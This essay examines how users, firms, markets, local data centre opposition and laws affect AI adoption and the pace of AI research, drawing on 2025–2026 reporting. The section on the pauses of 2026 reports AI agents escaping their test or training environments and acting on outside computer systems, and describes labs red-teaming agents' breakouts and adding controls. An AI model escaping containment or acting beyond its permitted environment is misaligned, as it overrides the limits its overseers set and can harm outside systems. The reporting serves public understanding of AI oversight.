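The best-known protest against an AI upgrade came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many people preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner. Some had built working habits around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

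OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates how many wanted to keep it, because most users had free accounts and couldn't choose it. Even so, users' protests delayed its retirement by only six months.

The same launch showed that people can miss out on better technology without objecting to it. Before GPT-5, paying users could select reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said only 7% of them used one on a given day. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning by itself. Within days, the share of paying users using reasoning had risen to 24%, and the share of free users had risen from under 1% to 7%. Many people had apparently never thought about which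 model to use.

### Upgrades that users can't refuse

When software runs on the provider's computers, the provider decides when to change it. Users who object can complain or move to a competitor, but they can't keep the old version, as they could with Windows 10. Some can run an open-weight model, which anyone may download and keep. People slow other upgrades by keeping the old version, but online delivery takes that option away from most of them.

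Firms that build products on AI models have more control over when they upgrade, because they can usually stay with a fixed version until the provider retires it. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A firm may need most of that time to check that its product still works with the replacement.

Even small changes in an upgrade can break systems that rely on the older version. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A person would have ignored the marks, but an automated system that expected plain code would have failed.

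Checking an update takes more work in regulated industries, where firms may have to show that the updated system is safe. Regulators can reduce this work. Since 2024, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration has let makers of AI medical devices seek approval for a plan of future changes. They then don't have to apply again for each change the plan covers, but they still have to test every update.

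Workers may need less retraining for each new AI model than one might expect. Three new generations of models came out during the study by He and colleagues, yet developers' gains kept growing as they used the tools more. This suggests that much of what they had learned still applied to the next model. But the study couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models, and one company's programmers may adapt more easily than most workers.

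### Is adoption speeding up?

AI adoption seemed to be slowing in late 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from Census Bureau data that the share of American workers using AI, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. It also cited a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues, in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September.

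The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to August 2026, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Firms have also adopted AI about as fast as they planned to. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that at the start of 2025 around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that the actual rate in June matched this. The late-2025 fall therefore looks more like a pause, or noise in the surveys, than the start of a decline.

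Griliches's measure of speed allows a rough comparison between AI and hybrid corn. A speed of 1 means adoption rises from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years, and a speed of 0.5 means the same rise takes eight. If every American firm eventually uses AI, answers to the Census Bureau's old question imply a speed of about 0.5 for 2024 and most of 2025, and answers to the new question imply about 0.4 for 2026. At those rates the rise would take eight to eleven years, which is slower than the adoption of hybrid corn in Iowa and closer to its adoption in the slowest southern areas.

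The apparent slowdown depends on the assumed ceiling, which is the share of firms that will ever adopt AI. If that share is half, both speeds are close to 0.5. As with any S-curve, the early data can't show which ceiling is right. The change of question also makes the comparison less reliable.

The data show more clearly that adoption is uneven. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Census Bureau found that adoption grew only among firms with at least 20 employees, and McKinsey found that only large organisations had expanded their use of agents. Large firms can spread the cost of testing and training over more workers. They may therefore pull further ahead as AI improves, even if the national average rises slowly.

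None of these surveys measures how far ordinary users lag behind the frontier. A shop that uses an old chatbot for advertisements and a bank that runs the newest agents each count as one firm using AI. To measure the gap, researchers would need to know which models firms use and for what.

The data also can't yet show whether the flat earnings are the bottom of a J-curve or a sign that AI will add little. If the J-curve explanation is right, then over the next few years firms that reorganised around AI in 2025 should outperform similar firms that didn't.

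## Whether friction outside the laboratories can slow AI research

AI research could accelerate even while other firms adopt AI slowly, because a laboratory can use its own models without waiting for anyone else. This is the main reply to the argument that friction outside the laboratories can slow AI research.

### Laboratories use their models first

Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the relevant AI systems internally, so a company could automate much of its research before outsiders noticed. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in June, after testing it and signing contracts with customers. By June, its researchers have used the model for five months and may have built much of the next one with its help. If a regulator or a public protest prevented the release, the researchers could still use the model.

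Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much computing goes to internal work. The company had to disclose its finances when it filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and the staff's own use of Claude.

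Anthropic's staff have also changed how they work. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, but the engineers evidently reorganised their work within about two years, while factory owners took decades to reorganise around electric motors. The engineers already understood the tool, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

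The feedback loop can continue without public adoption, but laboratories still need outsiders to pay for the computers, make the chips, supply the electricity and approve the buildings. A government could also forbid the research.

### Customers and investors

A laboratory's income can grow quickly even when adoption across the economy is slow. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion from January to September 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose by only a few percentage points. Much of Anthropic's growth came from heavy users. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) says that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 the year before. Existing customers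 were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

The half-year and quarterly figures are probably unaudited, since auditors normally certify only the annual accounts in such filings. Estimates for OpenAI are even less certain. In September, unnamed sources put its annual recurring revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) near $70 billion, a figure the company did not confirm.

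Spending on data centres is much larger than either company's revenue. The Financial Times estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. That total is based on plans rather than audited results, and it includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

Anthropic could maintain its present research for years without any customers. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. It was then spending about $18 billion a year on computing, so it had enough to pay for more than seven years of computing at that rate.

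Estimates of Anthropic's long-term commitments, mostly for computing, range from about $800 billion to $900 billion, although some depend on conditions and may never fall due. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, and the same reserve would cover about fifteen months of those payments. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so Anthropic needs either much higher sales or more money from investors to grow as planned.

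Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to customers finding rival models better. If he is right, the slowdown is evidence that business users can switch quickly, and the revenue Anthropic missed as a result went to another laboratory.

Investors can change their minds even faster. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes technology shares falling worldwide as investors doubted that data centres would pay for themselves quickly and borrowing became more expensive. Money had become harder to raise but was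 still available, and Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

A fall in customers' demand could even help research at first. Anthropic runs customers' requests and its own research on the same pool of computers, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If customers left suddenly, the company would still have the computers, and research could have up to 50% more computing than before. Research would suffer later, when the company signed smaller contracts for capacity. The collapse in consumer demand that Ford describes would therefore probably reach the laboratories after a delay, and more as slower growth in computing than as a sudden stop.

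How much that slowdown matters depends on the growth rate. In the table, the times are calculated from the rates.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Time for a tenfold rise | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 17 years |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Spending on hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of computing per dollar grew about 1.5-fold. If spending stopped growing but computing per dollar kept improving at that rate, a thousandfold rise in training compute would take seventeen years instead of five.

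Better software could make up for much of this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplying the three factors gives an 11-fold yearly rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). With spending frozen, the rise would be 4.5-fold. But if AI researchers doubled the pace of software progress, so that efficiency rose ninefold a year, effective compute would grow 13.5-fold, faster than before the freeze.

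This works only if software can keep improving without a matching increase in experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on this point. A shortage of money would do little to stop the feedback loop if thinking can replace experiments. Otherwise, outside friction could slow research a great deal, even though customers take no part in it.

### Electricity, chips and construction

Anthropic currently has more demand than it can serve. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". So the immediate limit on its sales is the supply of computers, not reluctant customers elsewhere in the economy.

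Large data centres need as much electricity as a city, and power companies expand slowly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, up from less than two years in 2008. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis after 122 days of work, using portable gas turbines while it waited for a full grid connection. But so many companies now want turbines that the manufacturers have waiting lists too.

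Memory chips are another constraint. AI processors need fast memory that only a few companies can make in quantity. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026. A new chip factory takes years to build, and memory makers are wary of building too many because past booms have ended with a glut and low prices.

AI can't easily remove the delays in getting new hardware. It might design a better chip in weeks, but a manufacturer still has to adapt the production line, make the chips and install them. A laboratory can avoid the wait only by improving the software it runs on the machines it already has.

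A shortage of computers may also slow adoption more than it slows research. Anthropic was turning away demand in the first half of 2026, yet it used at least twice as much computing for internal work as for paying customers. Managers who believe the company's survival depends on the next model have a good reason to limit customers' computing before limiting research. Over several years the shortage would limit both, because research can't use more than the total supply.

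### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported in August that in most American states at least one city or county had moved to pause data centre construction. In July, colleagues of New Mexico state representative Micaela Lara Cadena told her that her proposed statewide moratorium was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to pause new large projects on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The state is home to Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will supply computing to Oracle and OpenAI.

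Other states have gone further. New York already has a moratorium on data centres, and *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with strict rules for them is on its way to the governor. Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD calls a de facto moratorium (*Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). A Virginia state senator has proposed a three-year statewide pause.

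The most significant local pause so far is in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* reports that the county stopped taking applications for data centres and electrical substations for twelve months from 15 September 2026. Officials expect to spend several more months after that clearing the backlog. The county has 245 data centres in operation or under construction, and it expects the industry to provide 40% of its revenue in 2027. If a county that earns this much from data centres will pause applications, revenue alone may not persuade places that earn less to accept them.

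Voters' reasons for opposing data centres suggest that the opposition could last. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes an exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which big majorities opposed a data centre in their community. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters were the ones who opposed data centres. Developers could reduce the higher electricity bills, water use and diesel pollution that residents commonly object to, but that won't change the minds of people who object to AI itself.

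These measures are weaker than they sound. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) says that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court because it would exclude a legal use of land, so local governments adopt temporary pauses instead. KGOU's *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development* (2026) reports that Oklahoma City has extended its pause to the end of 2027. But the pause applies only to sites that could use more than 75 megawatts, and the city has exempted two projects. Nearby Edmond also extended its pause, though a council member said no developer had approached the city.

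A moratorium on new applications also leaves existing data centres running and lets developers build those that already have permits. It starts to limit computing capacity only when the blocked data centres would have opened, perhaps two or three years later. In the meantime, developers can apply in another state or country.

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that the industry plans to increase its computing capacity 2.5-fold every year, so each year's additions are 1.5 times the existing stock. If opposition blocked a fifth of the additions, capacity would grow 2.2-fold a year, and a tenfold rise would take 2.9 years instead of 2.5. To cut growth to 1.5-fold a year, opponents would have to block two thirds of all new capacity. Scattered local pauses on construction probably can't block that much, but pauses across many large states might come closer, especially if power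 and chips were also scarce.

### Laws that apply to research

Most AI rules apply when a company sells or uses a system, so they slow adoption without slowing internal research. The European Union's AI Act, for example, largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Other laws cover some activity inside the laboratory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to give the state government summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, but it doesn't limit how quickly they may improve those models.

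Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the European Union, either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify which measurements companies must report. A government could therefore learn of an intelligence explosion only after it had begun. They suggest that companies report how much of their research is done by AI systems, how fast their algorithms improve and who decides when to expand the systems' role. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at power stations.

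They also suggest stronger measures. A law could limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period, or allow further development only with adequate safeguards. Governments could prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres without switching off the services that customers use. These measures would act directly on the feedback loop, so they could slow it even if a laboratory had all the money and computers it wanted.

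But Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse a power to halt research by slowing every company except one it favours. They also note that governments would have to prepare in advance, because an explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking. The tenfold speed-up they calculate would take about a year and a half, less time than many legislatures take to pass a major law.

### The pauses of 2026

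A laboratory can also slow itself down. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, after AI agents got out of their intended test or training environments and acted on outside computer systems.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
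| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | At most eleven days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued while the largest were paused. Engineers also used the pause for security work that the company needed before it could run more capable models.

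After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October. For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought training was still paused. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

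If a laboratory stops completely for two weeks and then resumes at its old pace, it reaches every later milestone two weeks late, which barely changes long-run forecasts. How far it falls behind its rivals depends on how fast the field is moving. When software quality doubles every 4.5 months, two weeks of progress is about a tenth of a doubling. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be a whole doubling. A laboratory would therefore fall further behind by pausing alone when the feedback loop was strongest.

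Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to deal with this problem in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can tell the public what is happening, but they slow research only if someone acts on their reports.

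Anthropic's prospectus, published six weeks later, shows that the commitment is limited. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that its central business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. The company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. It also warns investors that using AI to speed up its own research may make its models improve faster than its safeguards. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic did delay training a powerful new model over security concerns, but it treats a lasting slowdown as something the whole industry has to do together.

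The AI Futures Project's July proposal, as Axios describes it, is for the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Laboratories would disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, accepted that its audience would probably not listen.

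The American government has so far refused to slow the industry. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord he then signed with six technology companies covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Since October, the clearest new restraints have come from states, counties and cities, which control land use and permits but have very little authority over what researchers do with the computers they already have.

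### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

Societies have slowed powerful technologies before. In the early 1970s, American officials expected the country to have about a thousand nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had about a hundred. Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising. Opposition slowed reactors partly by raising those costs further, as new safety rules and legal challenges lengthened construction and so increased the cost of borrowing.

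Supersonic passenger flight ended in a similar way. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the government banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, but only fourteen entered airline service. They burned a lot of fuel and could fly at full speed on few routes, and they were retired in 2003. No civil aircraft flew faster than sound for most of the next two decades.

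These cases refute the claim that people always adopt a technology once it becomes possible. They also suggest that AI's opponents could succeed without a complete ban, by causing delays and raising costs. Data centres are vulnerable to both, as reactors are, because they are large, expensive and easy to see, they need permits, and their owners often borrow to build them. Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, so a few governments could restrict the hardware if they agreed to.

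But neither technology had a feedback loop like the one in AI research. A faster aircraft doesn't design the next aircraft, and a reactor doesn't find a cheaper way to build reactors. Both industries also depended on customers. Concorde was of little use to its makers unless airlines bought it, whereas a model that does good research is valuable to its laboratory even if nobody else uses it. Halting construction also stops a reactor project entirely, but if a new data centre is blocked, researchers can still improve the software on existing machines.

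Competition between firms also makes restraint harder. A utility that cancelled a reactor could burn coal or gas instead and keep its customers. An AI laboratory that stops while others continue, by contrast, may lose customers, staff and investors within months, as Anthropic's slower third quarter suggests. A law that binds every firm in a country would reduce this problem, but the competition would then be between countries.

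States had only moderate reasons to compete over reactors and airliners. France built more than fifty reactors after the American industry had stalled, which gave it cheap electricity but no power over the United States. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might threaten to act first. Governments that believe this will be reluctant to let local opposition or high costs slow AI research.

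Military versions of both older technologies bear this out. Air forces kept flying supersonic aircraft throughout the ban on civil flights over land. The world's nuclear arsenals grew until 1986, long after American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and they shrank greatly only as Washington and Moscow agreed to treaties with inspections. An AI agreement would need inspections too, but missiles are much easier to count than software improvements. Inspectors could find a large data centre by its power supply and cooling equipment, but they would need access to its records to tell whether it was being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.
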